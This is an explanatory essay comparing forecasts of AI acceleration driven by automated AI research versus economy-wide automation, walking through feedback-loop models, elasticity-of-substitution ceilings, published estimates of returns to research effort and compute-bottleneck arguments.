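# Automating AI research or automating the whole economy: which would drive AI acceleration?

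## What are the two sides disagreeing about?

An intelligence explosion is a period of very fast progress in which AI systems help to build better AI systems, which then help to build even better ones. The mathematician I. J. Good proposed the idea in 1965. AI companies now use their own models to write code and analyse papers, but forecasters who expect AI to speed up its own development disagree about what would drive the acceleration. One side thinks it would be the automation of AI research, because software could then improve quickly even on the chips a company already owns. The other side expects it to be the automation of ordinary work throughout the economy, which would bring in the money for more chips, more data and larger models.

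*How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (Davidson and Houlden, 2025) models a case in which an AI company automates every job on its research staff. Thirty AI systems replace each human researcher, and each thinks thirty times as fast as a person, so the company has 900 times as much research labour as before. It buys no new chips. The automated researchers look for ways to train and run AI with less computation, and every success lets the same chips run more of them, or better ones. Within months the company might have far more capable AI than it started with, while the rest of the economy has barely changed.

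In the rival scenario, the acceleration comes from automation across the economy rather than from a single company. AI systems take over bookkeeping, customer service and programming in thousands of firms, and later, with robots, jobs in warehouses and factories. The firms pay for this work, and the money goes into chips, power supply and data centres, which AI companies use to train models that can take on further jobs. The change would be obvious, because waves of automation would unsettle labour markets well before growth became explosive. Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett defend this scenario in *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* (2025), published by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI. They suggest calling it a "general automation explosion".

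### The terms

AI research, or AI R&D, is the work of designing, training and testing AI systems, including the engineering and experiments involved. If an engineer tries a new training recipe on a small model and fixes the code when it crashes, all of that work is AI research.

Compute is the computing power of AI chips. A laboratory with 100,000 chips might use half of them to serve customers, a third to train its next model and the rest to test research ideas. The computing power used for those tests is called experimental compute, and the laboratory would run short of it if it suddenly had 900 times as much research labour.

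Algorithmic efficiency measures how little computation it takes to reach a given level of capability. According to OpenAI figures cited in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025), the computation needed to train an image-recognition system to a fixed standard fell 44-fold between 2012 and 2019. For language models, the paper cites an Epoch estimate that efficiency doubled about every eight months from 2012 to 2023, with a plausible range of five to fourteen months. Better software can also give a model abilities that no earlier model had. These abilities are much harder to measure than efficiency gains, but Eth and Davidson think they may matter more.

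The two sides disagree about which of two feedback loops would drive AI acceleration. In the research loop, better AI does AI research, which produces still better AI. In the economic loop, AI raises revenue or output, which pays for more chips, data and research, and these produce better AI.

A loop can keep growing without accelerating. Savings at a fixed rate of interest, for example, take the same number of years to double each time. Each doubling comes sooner than the last only if doubling the input more than doubles the output. If output less than doubles, the loop still helps, but progress slows after the initial boost. In a software intelligence explosion, the research loop would keep accelerating through software improvements, with no growth in chips.

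An elasticity is the percentage change in an output that follows a one percent change in one input. Erdil and Barnett put the elasticity of US output with respect to labour at about 0.6, so one percent more labour, with everything else unchanged, would raise output by about 0.6 percent.

The elasticity of substitution is a separate quantity, and much of the dispute hangs on it. It describes how easily one input replaces another: formally, the percentage by which the ratio of two inputs shifts when their relative price changes by one percent. A taxi firm with ten cars on the road gains nothing from an eleventh driver on the same shift, so there the elasticity is zero. For cases in between, economists often use the formula

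Y = (½L^ρ + ½C^ρ)^(1/ρ), with elasticity of substitution σ = 1/(1 − ρ).

Suppose research labour (L) and compute (C) have equal weight and both start at 1, and C stays fixed. When σ is exactly 1, the formula reduces to the square root of L × C, so a millionfold increase in labour raises research output a thousandfold, and output can keep growing without limit as labour increases. A modest reduction in σ to 0.7 caps output at about five times its starting level, however much labour the laboratory adds.

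Davidson and Houlden set this elasticity at 1 and call the assumption important. Erdil and Barnett's Epoch AI article uses 0.7, taken from a study of labour and capital in US manufacturing, and concludes that at this value a software explosion would end before efficiency had improved tenfold. Erdil and Barnett say they know of no good estimate for AI research itself, so both choices rest on analogy or convenience.

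### Software, chip designs and chip factories

The choice between "research" and "the economy" is coarser than it needs to be, because AI could improve its own inputs at several points. Tom Davidson, Rose Hadshar and William MacAskill sort these into three loops in *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025), published by Forethought, a research organisation that studies how the world might prepare for advanced AI. The table gives their estimates, which they label very rough, of how much room effective compute has to grow. Effective compute is compute adjusted for algorithmic efficiency, so doubling the efficiency counts the same as doubling the number of chips.

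| Loop | What AI takes over | Main delay | Chance that this loop alone sustains acceleration | Room for growth in effective compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Research at AI companies | Training a new model: about three months | About 50% | About 12 factors of ten |
| Chip technology | Research at chip designers, chip makers and their suppliers | Fitting new technology into factories and printing chips: many months | About 65% | About 6 factors of ten |
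| Chip production | Building and running chip factories, down to the mining of raw materials | Building new factories: years | About 80% | About 5 factors of ten with energy captured on Earth |

The effects of the feedback loops would add up. The paper estimates a chance of acceleration of about 75 percent if the software and chip technology loops run together, and about 90 percent if all three loops do. Both estimates leave out regulation, war and other human obstacles.

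The odds rise down the table as the delays lengthen. Forethought gives the physical loop better odds than the software loop because robots that can build robots and factories roughly double output when inputs double, almost by definition, whereas software improvements get harder to find. The software side differs in thinking that the software loop would probably start first and run fastest, and that it has a fair chance of advancing AI a long way before any new factory opens.

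The paper also allows for other outcomes. In the gradual scenario, software and chip technology cannot accelerate even together, but the whole chip industry expands, at first at about its 2020 to 2024 pace and then faster. In the bumpy scenario, software improves about a thousandfold, then stalls until industry catches up. In the rapid scenario, software improves at least a millionfold within months. The gradual scenario is compatible with Erdil and Barnett's view that AI could speed up the supply of chips only if companies deployed it throughout the semiconductor supply chain, and probably in the industries that feed that chain as well.

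The economic loop is still wider than Forethought's chip-production loop because it can be funded by AI's revenue and does not need robots in the chip factories. If AI earns enough by answering customers and writing software, that revenue can pay human workers to build the factories. This also closes the loop, though at the speed of human construction.

Both sides think very fast economic growth is possible. Erdil and Barnett expect broad automation to accelerate growth, perhaps to ten times today's rate or higher. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) starts from the prospect that AI able to speed up research could bring a century of technological progress in a few years.

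### Order, strength and value

The two sides are often arguing about three different questions that need separate answers: which work AI takes over first, which feedback loop is strong enough to accelerate AI, and where most of the economic value arises.

The two sides disagree about how early AI research will be automated. Erdil and Barnett argue that a researcher's job takes far more than reasoning, since it also involves managing long projects, coordinating with colleagues, using ordinary software and, in most sciences, doing physical work. By the time AI can do all of that, they say, it will already have taken over a large share of more routine jobs. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill expect software research to be automated early because it is entirely virtual, and AI companies can generate the training data and observe their own workflows. These positions conflict less than they seem to.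 Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill rank software research ahead of chip design and chip manufacture, but call centre work could still be automated before all three. Erdil and Barnett draw much of their evidence from occupations such as medical science, which require laboratory work that AI research does not.

The two sides disagree most sharply about the strength of the software loop. Davidson and Houlden predict that a software explosion would probably last through at least several tenfold gains in efficiency. They say Erdil and Barnett hold the opposite view, that it would end before the first tenfold gain was complete.

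Erdil and Barnett chose to argue about the economic value of AI. They are responding to Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Sam Altman of OpenAI, who have all described scientific research as a main way, or the main way, AI will benefit the world. Erdil and Barnett answer that formal research accounts for a small part of past growth, and that firms gain most by automating whatever they now spend the most on, which is labour in general. Eth and Davidson can accept all of this because their subject is the speed of AI progress, which a feedback loop inside a few laboratories could determine while bringing in very little revenue.

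Several mixed positions are therefore coherent:

- AI takes over AI research early and sets off a software explosion, and most of the value still arises later, when the resulting systems go to work in hospitals, offices and building sites.
- AI takes over AI research early, progress speeds up for a while, and then the automated researchers run short of compute. From then on, the pace depends on how fast revenue can buy chips.
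- Ordinary jobs go first, as Erdil and Barnett expect, and a software explosion follows once AI can do research too, in a world that has meanwhile built far more data centres.

Erdil and Barnett accept that a technology able to automate all research, and used for nothing else, would add at least a few percentage points a year to economic growth, but they deny that research would be its most valuable use. By "research" they mean research in every field, from drugs to materials. A small contribution from all that research to past growth is only weak evidence of whether AI researchers working on AI could speed up AI.

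### The people and the course of the dispute

The two camps started out close to each other and use much of the same data. Tamay Besiroglu co-founded Epoch AI in 2022, and Erdil and Barnett worked there as researchers. In 2023 Tom Davidson published a model of AI progress that covered hardware research and rising spending on compute as well as software. In 2024 Besiroglu and colleagues estimated how much software improves when research effort grows, and Davidson and Houlden write that their own paper and Eth and Davidson's both draw heavily on those estimates. Erdil and Barnett cite their own earlier estimates that a software explosion would be about as likely as not if research effort were the only input. This is close to Forethought's figure for the software loop. The two sides disagree about whether research effort can be treated as the only input.

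Most of the founding texts appeared in 2025. Forethought published *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* on 11 March, the paper on the three loops on 17 March and Eth and Davidson's report on 26 March. Erdil and Barnett's article, published the same year, presents only their own views, since Epoch's staff do not agree on the question. On 4 August, Davidson and Houlden published a piece that tried to estimate how large a software explosion would be. A further group, mainly economists, models both loops together rather than choosing between them. Davidson partly belongs to this group too, through his 2023 model and another he published with colleagues in 2025.

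Between these papers, on 17 April 2025, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil launched Mechanize, a startup that aimed to automate the whole economy. In *Announcing Mechanize, Inc* (2025), they bet that most of AI's value would come from ordinary labour rather than from "geniuses in a data center", a phrase that echoes Amodei's, and they sized the market by workers' wages, about $18 trillion a year in the United States and $60 trillion worldwide. Dyos (2025), in *A tech founder is getting skewered online*, reported that Barnett had already left Epoch and that the other two planned to leave within about a month. The company's product was to be training environments, which are simulated tasks with automatic scoring in which a model learns by trial and error. The Decoder's *Mechanize is building digital offices to train AI agents* repeats Besiroglu's comparison of building one to "creating a very boring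 video game", as well as the founders' estimates that automating all computer work would take ten to thirty years.

The launch drew criticism from people who fear an intelligence explosion. Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi), in *You Better Mechanize*, quotes the physicist Anthony Aguirre, who thought that automating most human labour would contribute directly to runaway AI progress and that the two could not be separated. Mowshowitz added that data for teaching AI to do many jobs could easily make models more intelligent in general. If they are right, a company working on the economic loop also speeds up the research loop, whichever loop its founders believe is stronger.

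Mechanize's later history lends this some support. By 2026 it was selling its environments to the leading AI laboratories, and it had chosen software engineering as its first target. On 6 August, *Google may spend $1.5bn on a 35-person startup* (Dina, 2026) relayed a Business Insider report that Google was in talks over a deal worth more than $1.5 billion to improve its AI's coding. On 12 September, Sina's Chinese-language report *Google completes its talent acquisition of the startup Mechanize* (2026), also relying on Business Insider, described the hiring deal as complete and noted that Besiroglu's LinkedIn profile placed him at Google DeepMind from August. Software engineering is an ordinary occupation with a large payroll, and it is also much of AI researchers' daily work. A model that learns it can therefore earn revenue from customers and speed up the laboratory that trained it.

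## How could automated AI research speed up AI without more chips?

AI can do more research with the same chips if its software improves. If a company halves the computation that each automated researcher needs, it can run twice as many. It can also use better training methods to make each one more capable.

The starting workforce of automated researchers could already be very large. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) estimate that OpenAI alone has enough chips to generate about ten trillion tokens a day. Tokens are the fragments of text that a language model reads or writes. On a benchmark of AI research tasks, models produced about 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours. If that counts as one researcher's working day, the chips could supply the labour of about 20 million researchers, compared with the thousands that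 the leading companies employ. Allowing for a tenfold error in either direction gives a range of 2 million to 200 million.

This estimate assumes that AI that matches a human expert would cost about as much to run as today's systems, but at first it might cost far more. Eth and Davidson describe a case in which a system has to think for thousands of seconds to match one second of an expert's thought, so ten million copies do the work of only a few thousand people. The cost would then fall as software improved.

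Chan and colleagues' September 2026 paper reviews the evidence for a software intelligence explosion and recommends policies to prepare for one. Its 22 authors include the deep learning pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson are also authors, so the paper's broad agreement with Forethought's work is not independent confirmation.

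### When does one improvement pay for the next?

Eth and Davidson explain the loop with a toy example. One automated researcher writes one paper a month, and two papers contain enough good ideas to double efficiency. After two months, the same chips can run two researchers. Ideas get harder to find, so the next doubling takes six papers, which two researchers write in three months. The doubling after that takes 18 papers, which four researchers write in four and a half months. The workforce keeps growing, but each doubling takes longer than the last.

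Now suppose that each doubling takes only 50% more papers than the last. The second doubling takes three papers, which two researchers finish in a month and a half. The third takes four and a half papers, which four researchers finish in just over a month. Each doubling takes three quarters as long as the one before, so in theory an infinite number of them would fit into eight months. The dividing line between speeding up and slowing down is where the number of papers exactly doubles each time, because the workforce doubles too and the pace stays the same.

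Economists describe the same contest with a growth equation:

dA/dt = δ R^λ A^(1−β)

- A is the level of software, and dA/dt is the speed at which it improves.
- R is research effort, counted in researchers of equal productivity.
- δ is a constant that sets the units.
- λ measures how much it helps to have more researchers working in parallel. At λ = 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. At λ = 0.5, they make it only about 41 percent faster, because they duplicate each other's work or wait for each other's results.
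- β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. For a given number of researchers, each doubling of A divides the growth rate by 2^β.

Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate of software, g = δ R^λ A^(−β). While humans do the research, R grows because companies hire people. If software grows at a steady rate during that time, the gain from extra researchers must exactly offset the growing difficulty of the ideas. In other words, λ times the growth rate of R equals β times the growth rate of A. It follows that

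growth rate of A ÷ growth rate of R = λ/β = r.

This ratio is the returns to research effort, r, which is the number of times software doubles when cumulative research effort doubles once. (Under steady growth, current and cumulative effort grow at the same rate.) Researchers can therefore try to measure r from past data, before AI has automated anything.

After full automation, research effort depends on the software itself. If twice as good software supplies twice as much research labour, then R = kA for some constant k, and the growth rate becomes

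g = δ k^λ A^(λ−β).

Growth now speeds up as A rises if λ is greater than β, or equivalently if r is greater than 1. It stays steady if r = 1 and slows if r is below 1. The step R = kA is exact when better software only lets the same chips run more copies of a model. When better software makes the model more capable instead, modelers have to decide how many extra copies the added capability is worth. They usually assume that R is still proportional to A, which Chan and colleagues call potentially questionable.

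With λ = 1, β is 1/r, so each doubling of software multiplies the growth rate by 2^(1−1/r). The table shows the results for four values of r if the first doubling after automation takes a month. The sequences for r = 0.7 and r = 3 follow examples by Eth and Davidson.

| r | Growth rate after each doubling | Length of the next four doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.74 times as high | 41, 55, 74 and 100 days |
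| 1 | Unchanged | One month each |
| 1.5 | 1.26 times as high | 24, 19, 15 and 12 days |
| 3 | 1.59 times as high | 19, 12, 7.6 and 4.8 days |

A lower λ leaves the threshold at r = 1 but makes growth speed up or slow down more gradually. At r = 1.5 and λ = 0.5, for instance, each doubling raises the growth rate by only 12 percent. Two laboratories with the same r but different λ could therefore see growth accelerate at very different rates.

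For any r above 1, the equation leads to infinite progress in a finite time. For r = 1.5 in the table, that time would be less than five months. Nobody expects this to happen. Chan and colleagues note that some problems have to be solved in sequence and that chips can run only so fast. They also note that economists have tested equations of this kind on growth of a few percent a year, far below the rates discussed here.

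### A large speed-up without an explosion

The threshold determines whether progress keeps accelerating after automation, but the size of the first jump depends on how much research labour automation adds. If automation multiplies R by some factor, the growth rate immediately rises by that factor to the power λ, whatever r is.

*How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* describes a scenario with thirty times as many researchers, each thinking thirty times as fast. Under Davidson and Houlden's median assumptions, this 900-fold increase in research labour makes software progress only about 15 times as fast, because experimental compute stays the same. Research output grows with the square root of thinking speed, so the faster thinking speeds up software progress about 5.5 times. The extra researchers add a further factor of 2.8, which is smaller because parallel researchers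 get in each other's way.

Other methods produced estimates in a similar range. Five AI researchers, asked about the same scenario, expected total AI progress to become 2 to 20 times as fast, with a geometric mean of 5. Software supplies about half of all progress, so this implies that software would improve about 10 times as fast. When the same researchers estimated each source of the speed-up separately, their answers implied a 28-fold speed-up. Davidson and Houlden settled on a range of 2 to 32, with a median of 8. They chose a cautious figure partly because weaker AI systems would have made some of the easy gains before full automation. The sample was only five people, none of whom has worked with such a system.

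A jump of this size matters even if r is well below 1. Suppose software doubles every six months today (Eth and Davidson's rough estimate), automation makes progress eight times as fast, and r is 0.7 with λ = 1. The first doubling then takes about three weeks, and each later doubling takes about 35 percent longer than the one before. Progress slows to today's pace only after software has doubled seven times, a 128-fold improvement. Those doublings take about 15 months, compared with three and a half years at today's pace.

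So evidence that r is below 1 would rule out self-sustaining acceleration, but AI could still progress very fast for a year. A sceptic who argues that automated research would change little also has to show that the initial speed-up would be small.

### How researchers estimate r

To estimate r, researchers need to know how fast software has improved and how fast research effort has grown. They usually measure software progress by gains in the algorithmic efficiency of training, and often measure research effort by the number of people who have published papers in the field.

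The most widely used estimate of r comes from Epoch AI's work on computer vision (AI that interprets images). Its central value is 1.4, with a range from 0.8 to 2.4. Eth and Davidson also report Epoch's central values for computer chess (0.8), linear programming (1.1), the amount of data that game-playing systems need (1.6) and programs that solve logic puzzles (3.5). Their own rough estimate for algorithms in general is about 4, because the typical algorithm improved by 28 percent a year while the number of programmers and computer science graduates in the United States grew by about 7 percent a year.

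These figures leave out the improvements companies make after the main training run, such as extra fine-tuning or added tools and instructions. They also leave out new capabilities, which may be worth more than cheaper versions of old ones. Eth and Davidson think each omission could double r, and arrive at a range of 1 to 4. They then lower it to between 0.5 and 2, because past researchers had more chips every year and automated researchers on fixed hardware would not. They put the chance of a software explosion at between 30 and 60 percent, provided that chips stay fixed and people do not intervene.

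Davidson and Houlden make similar adjustments one at a time. They start from 1.4 and double it to 2.8, because a model that makes better use of its training becomes more capable as well as cheaper. Improvements after training bring it to 4. They reduce it to 3 because experimental compute would stop growing, and then to 1.7 because researchers would no longer have ever larger machines to invent new methods for. Finally, they subtract 0.5, assuming that returns will have worsened by 2030, which leaves a median of 1.2 and a range of 0.4 to 3.6.

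The final value is close to the starting value only because large corrections in both directions cancel out. The first doubling is especially important, because without it the other steps would give about 0.6. That doubling is based on small machine learning experiments and studies of human productivity, neither of which is direct evidence about AI doing AI research.

Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill made newer estimates in 2025. Their central values range from 1.2 to 1.9 across three areas of AI research, according to Chan and colleagues. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) compares published estimates and gives 1.89 for language models and 1.26 for computer vision. The table lists these with the other estimates.

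| Estimate | Basis | Central value of r | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, used by Eth and Davidson | Computer vision | 1.4 | 0.8 to 2.4 |
| Eth and Davidson | Several fields, adjusted for fixed chips | None given | 0.5 to 2 |
| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision with five adjustments | 1.2 | 0.4 to 3.6 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73 to 2.09 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07 to 3.21 |

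Only the range for language models lies wholly above 1. This is also the most relevant field, since automated researchers would most likely be based on language models. But these estimates may be too high. They come from years in which companies rapidly increased the compute they used, so some of the gains credited to researchers may have come from more chips. Chan and colleagues give the example of the transformer, the design behind today's language models, which brings large gains in big training runs but fairly small ones in small runs.

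Other errors could push r up. Even a huge number of mediocre researchers may be unable to replace one genius, in which case a more capable model contributes more than the standard equation allows. Counting authors will make the estimate of r too high or too low if the count leaves out a neighbouring field that supplied important ideas and grew faster or slower than the counted field.

Chan and colleagues use Ho and Whitfill's numbers to estimate how fast progress might accelerate. Averaged over the three areas, λ is 1.40 and β is 1.01. With these values, each doubling of software takes about 76 percent as long as the last. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, progress would be ten times as fast as today after about 17 months.

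That calculation uses an unusual value of λ, 1.40, which means that twice as many researchers would make progress 2.6 times as fast. Most economists expect parallel researchers to duplicate some of each other's work, which would put λ below 1. With λ = 1 and the same r, the tenfold increase would take about 23 months. However, the calculation also starts at today's pace, and including an initial jump from automation would make the whole sequence happen sooner.

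### Simulating the explosion

An r above 1 cannot last forever, because there is a limit to what a given set of chips can do. Davidson and Houlden therefore built a simulation in which r falls a little with every doubling of software and reaches zero at an assumed limit. Progress accelerates while r is above 1 and slows afterwards. They ran the simulation many times, with random values for the initial speed-up, r and the distance to the limit.

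The limit is the hardest of these to estimate. Davidson and Houlden start with the human brain, which performs perhaps 10^24 operations while a person grows up and learns a profession. They suppose that the first AI able to automate its own research will take about 10^28 operations to train, so software could become about 10,000 times as efficient before it matched human learning. The true figure might be anywhere from a hundred to a million.

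Human learning is probably not the limit either. Language models learn most efficiently with about 20 pieces of data for each adjustable connection. A brain has around 100 trillion connections but, if it takes in one piece of data each second, it takes in only about a billion in thirty years. If the same rule held for brains, a model with fewer connections and far more data could match a brain while using 10 to 100,000 times less computation in training. Using arguments like this, Davidson and Houlden place the limit between 6 and 16 factors of ten above the first fully automated AI researchers. They admit the estimate involves a fair amount of guesswork.

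The simulation gave these results, where a "year of progress" means a year at the recent pace from better software and more chips together:

| Amount of progress | Chance of reaching it within one year | Chance of reaching it within four months |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years | About 60% | About 40% |
| At least 10 years | About 20% | About 10% |

AI took three years to progress from GPT-2 to the first version of ChatGPT, and another three to reach o3, a reasoning model that OpenAI released in 2025. Software has supplied only about half of recent progress, so three years of total progress from software alone would require six years' worth of the usual software gains.

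AI could make ten years of progress in one year only if the limit on software improvement is more than ten orders of magnitude away and returns to research stay high until software is close to that limit. Davidson and Houlden think this is plausible but unlikely. They rule out thirty years of progress in one year unless AI finds a radically new way of making progress.

In a typical run, most of the acceleration comes from the initial jump in the speed of software progress. Under Davidson and Houlden's median assumptions, each of the first doublings after automation takes only about 3 percent less time than the one before, and within a few doublings r drops below 1 and the doublings start to take longer. The 60 percent chance of three fast years is therefore mostly a forecast that full automation would make software progress several times as fast and that the effect would last for some months.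 The rarer, more extreme runs depend much more on r. Davidson and Houlden describe their estimate as a back-of-the-envelope calculation and put little faith in the exact numbers.

### What if AI never automates all of AI research?

The analysis so far assumes that AI can do every research task from the start. Tadepalli, a researcher at GovAI, an AI governance research organisation, drops this assumption in a paper dated October 2026. In Tadepalli's model, AI can do a growing share of research tasks, which approaches 100 percent but never reaches it.

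The model also drops the assumption that enough weak researchers can replace any strong one. Tadepalli gives the example of Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. The standard equation implies that some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Radford, which few people would believe.

Better software can help research in two ways in this model. Greater capability lets AI do a larger share of the tasks. Greater efficiency means that each unit of compute yields more output on the tasks AI can already do. Neither can make up for the lack of the other:

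- If only efficiency improves, AI does its share of the work almost for free, but people still have to do the rest, and they soon set the pace. Economists call this the Baumol effect.
- If only capability improves, a company spreads the same amount of automated labour over more and more tasks. The share of human work shrinks, but the total amount of research stops growing.

An explosion therefore needs both λη > β and λμ > (1−σ)β. When A rises by one percent, output per unit of compute rises by η percent and the share of tasks that only humans can do shrinks by μ percent. The elasticity of substitution between tasks is σ, which Tadepalli sets at 0.61. Dividing through turns the two conditions into two rates of return, and both must be greater than 1:

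efficiency returns = λη/β

capability returns = λμ/((1−σ)β)

The efficiency condition is still r > 1, but r now measures only how efficiently AI can do tasks it has already learned. The capability condition describes how quickly people stop limiting research. When the share of tasks that people do halves, the same people can concentrate on fewer tasks. At σ = 0.61, this raises the ceiling on total research output almost sixfold.

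Tadepalli estimates efficiency returns by dividing the growth rate of efficiency, 0.92 a year, by the growth rate of research staff at leading laboratories, 0.86 a year. These are continuous rates, equivalent to efficiency growing about 2.5-fold and staff about 2.4-fold each year. The estimate is 1.07, with a 95 percent interval from 0.45 to 2.52.

Capability is harder to measure because nobody has a full list of AI research tasks. Tadepalli uses the time horizon, a measure from the evaluation organisation METR of how long a skilled person would need for tasks that an AI model completes in 50 percent of attempts. The horizon has doubled about every 131 days since 2023, and Tadepalli attributes 46 percent of its growth to software. From the spread of task lengths in METR's tests, Tadepalli calculates that each doubling automates about 60 percent of the work that only humans could do before.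 This gives capability returns of 3.45, with an interval from 0.60 to 8.22.

The 60 percent figure comes from only 15 tasks that took people more than four hours. If Tadepalli fits the curve to all tasks longer than one hour instead, capability returns fall to about 1.4. METR's tests also have clear goals and automatic scoring, which much real research lacks.

Tadepalli then drew 200,000 combinations of values from the ranges for each input. Both conditions held in 49 percent of draws, only the capability condition in 37 percent, only the efficiency condition in 7 percent, and neither in 7 percent. Tadepalli warns against reading the 49 percent as the probability of an explosion, since it depends on ranges chosen to cover the published evidence. Efficiency returns were lower than capability returns in 80 percent of draws, which is a more robust result.

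The outcome depends heavily on how fast efficiency is improving. Tadepalli's figure of 0.92 is a weighted average of four estimates. The estimate with the most weight, 1.17, is based on falling prices for running openly available models. Used alone, it would give efficiency returns of 1.36. The lowest estimate, 0.09, counts only language-model improvements that help equally at every scale of training. It would give efficiency returns of about 0.1, far too low for an explosion. If most past gains depended on larger training runs, research on a fixed stock of chips might improve efficiency at a rate closer to the lowest estimate than to the average.

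Tadepalli's model has limits that matter for the wider dispute. It leaves out compute for experiments, which may be the biggest obstacle to the research loop. It also represents AI that chooses research directions better than any human as merely more efficient at that task, although forecasters who expect an explosion often put great weight on such superhuman judgement. In the model, people always keep some of the work, so it cannot describe what happens if AI takes over all of it.

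### Does retraining take too long?

Even if r is well above 1, a company may have to train a new model before it benefits from a new idea. The largest training runs can take three months or more. If each generation of AI can design only a somewhat better successor, and each successor needs three months of training, the loop can repeat only about four times a year.

Eth and Davidson reply that a company can improve a model without retraining it from scratch, through fine-tuning, better instructions and better tools. It can also use some of its efficiency gains to shorten training. If training became 30 times as efficient, the company could finish its next run in a third of the time and still have a tenfold gain left for a more powerful model.

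If each training run is shorter than the last by a fixed proportion, the total time stays finite however many runs there are. If the first run takes two months and each later run takes 75 percent as long as the one before, the total stays under eight months. At 90 percent, it stays under 20 months. With a first run of three months, the limits are 12 and 30 months. Companies would also have a strong reason to accept shorter runs, because a model that took months to train would be out of date before it was ready.

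If a company uses an efficiency gain to shorten training runs, it can't use that same gain to make the model better, so the loop accelerates less than the simple equation predicts. In a separate toy model, Davidson estimated that retraining would make the path from full automation to strongly superhuman AI one to three times as long, though that model assumes each training run builds on the last one instead of starting from scratch. Davidson and Houlden also ran a version of their simulation in which companies train each new model from scratch, and their broad conclusion about the first year still held.

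There is little evidence about how much any of these remedies would help. Chan and colleagues say they have no direct evidence on how much slow processes such as training would hold back progress. Retraining is a bigger problem for the fastest forecasts than for the idea of an explosion itself. The simulation gives about a 40 percent chance of three years of progress within four months. That leaves time for little more than one training run of today's length, so most of the gain would have to come from much shorter runs or from improvements to existing models.

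## Would a fixed supply of chips stop the research loop?

AI researchers usually can't tell whether a new training recipe works just by thinking about it. They have to train one model with the recipe and one without it, then compare them. If a laboratory's automated researchers multiply a thousandfold while its chips stay the same, most of their ideas will wait to be tested.

Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett base their case against a software intelligence explosion on this problem. In their Epoch AI article, they treat research as a process with two inputs, thought and experimental data, and argue that a surplus of one is unlikely to make up for a shortage of the other. They point out that, of the software fields they compare, AI has had the fastest software progress and the fastest growth in experimental compute, each at a rate of three- to fourfold a year. They add that people have automated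 parts of research for decades, first with software libraries and recently with language models, yet science has not sped up dramatically.

Erdil and Barnett concede that this evidence is weak. Two quantities can grow together without either being necessary for the other, and past automation always left some of the work to people. Their argument therefore depends mostly on the elasticity of substitution (σ) between research labour and experimental compute.

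### Where the ceiling comes from

The ceiling follows from the equal-weight formula for research output, Y = (½L^ρ + ½C^ρ)^(1/ρ), in which labour L and experimental compute C both start at 1 and ρ = (σ − 1)/σ. When σ is below 1, ρ is negative, so L^ρ shrinks towards zero as labour grows. With unlimited labour, that term disappears. Only the compute term is left, and since C is still 1,

highest possible Y = (½)^(1/ρ) = 2^(σ/(1−σ)).

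At σ = 0.7 the exponent is about 2.33, which gives the fivefold ceiling. A laboratory would get most of this gain early. Ten times the labour raises output 2.4-fold and 900 times raises it 4.5-fold, so labour beyond that adds very little.

The table shows how sharply the ceiling depends on σ.

| σ | Research output with 900 times the labour | Research output with unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 2 |
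| 0.67 | 3.7 | 4 |
| 0.7 | 4.5 | 5 |
| 0.83 | 10 | 32 |
| 0.87 | 13 | About 100 |
| 0.91 | 17 | About 1,000 |
| 1 | 30 | No limit |

*How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* bases its forecast of a 15-fold speed-up on the bottom row, with a reduction for duplicated work. That speed-up would be impossible at σ = 0.7.

A ceiling also means that progress must eventually slow. Ideas get harder to find, so a laboratory needs ever more research output to keep up its pace, and at the ceiling it can't get more. Suppose progress jumps at once to five times today's pace, and the returns to research effort, r, are 1.4, Epoch's central value for computer vision. If researchers don't duplicate each other's work, the pace falls back to today's after software has improved by a factor of 5^1.4, or a little under ten. If software doubles every six months today, that improvement would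 take about ten months, compared with about twenty at today's pace. Erdil and Barnett do not show how they concluded that an explosion would end before a tenfold improvement, but they may have used a similar calculation.

The ceiling is also sensitive to the assumption that the inputs have equal weights. At σ = 0.7, it rises to about 25 if compute has a quarter of the weight and falls to about 2 if compute has three quarters. A firm that minimizes its costs will spend on each input in proportion to how much that input affects output, so spending is a rough guide to the weights. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, cite an estimate that researchers' pay made up about a third of the cost of training AI models. If compute made up the rest, the ceiling at σ = 0.7 would be only 2.6.

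### Is a factory a good guide to a laboratory?

Erdil and Barnett offer the manufacturing figure of 0.7 as one example of how inputs limit each other. Tom Davidson disputes the comparison in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a research note he describes as rough. He has heard that economists' estimates for various parts of the economy range from about 0.45 to 0.87, and gives several reasons to expect a higher value in AI research.

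One problem is that the ratio of labour to capital often varies only about twofold in the studies behind these estimates. A software explosion would raise the ratio of labour to compute by many factors of ten, and nobody has tested the formula over such a range.

Most estimates of σ also cover short periods, when a factory's extra workers have to share the existing machines. Over decades, firms invent ways of working that suit the workers and machines they have, and σ looks closer to 1. Davidson credits this explanation to the economist Charles Jones. Automated researchers who think very fast might reorganise a laboratory within days or weeks, so the long-run value could apply almost at once.

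The manufacturing data also measure the number of workers but not their ability. Davidson cites a survey in which eight AI researchers guessed how much faster AI progress would be if every researcher at a company were as good as its best one rather than its median one. Their median answer was six times as fast. If they were assuming a fixed stock of chips, then by their guess better researchers alone would exceed a fivefold limit on the speedup.

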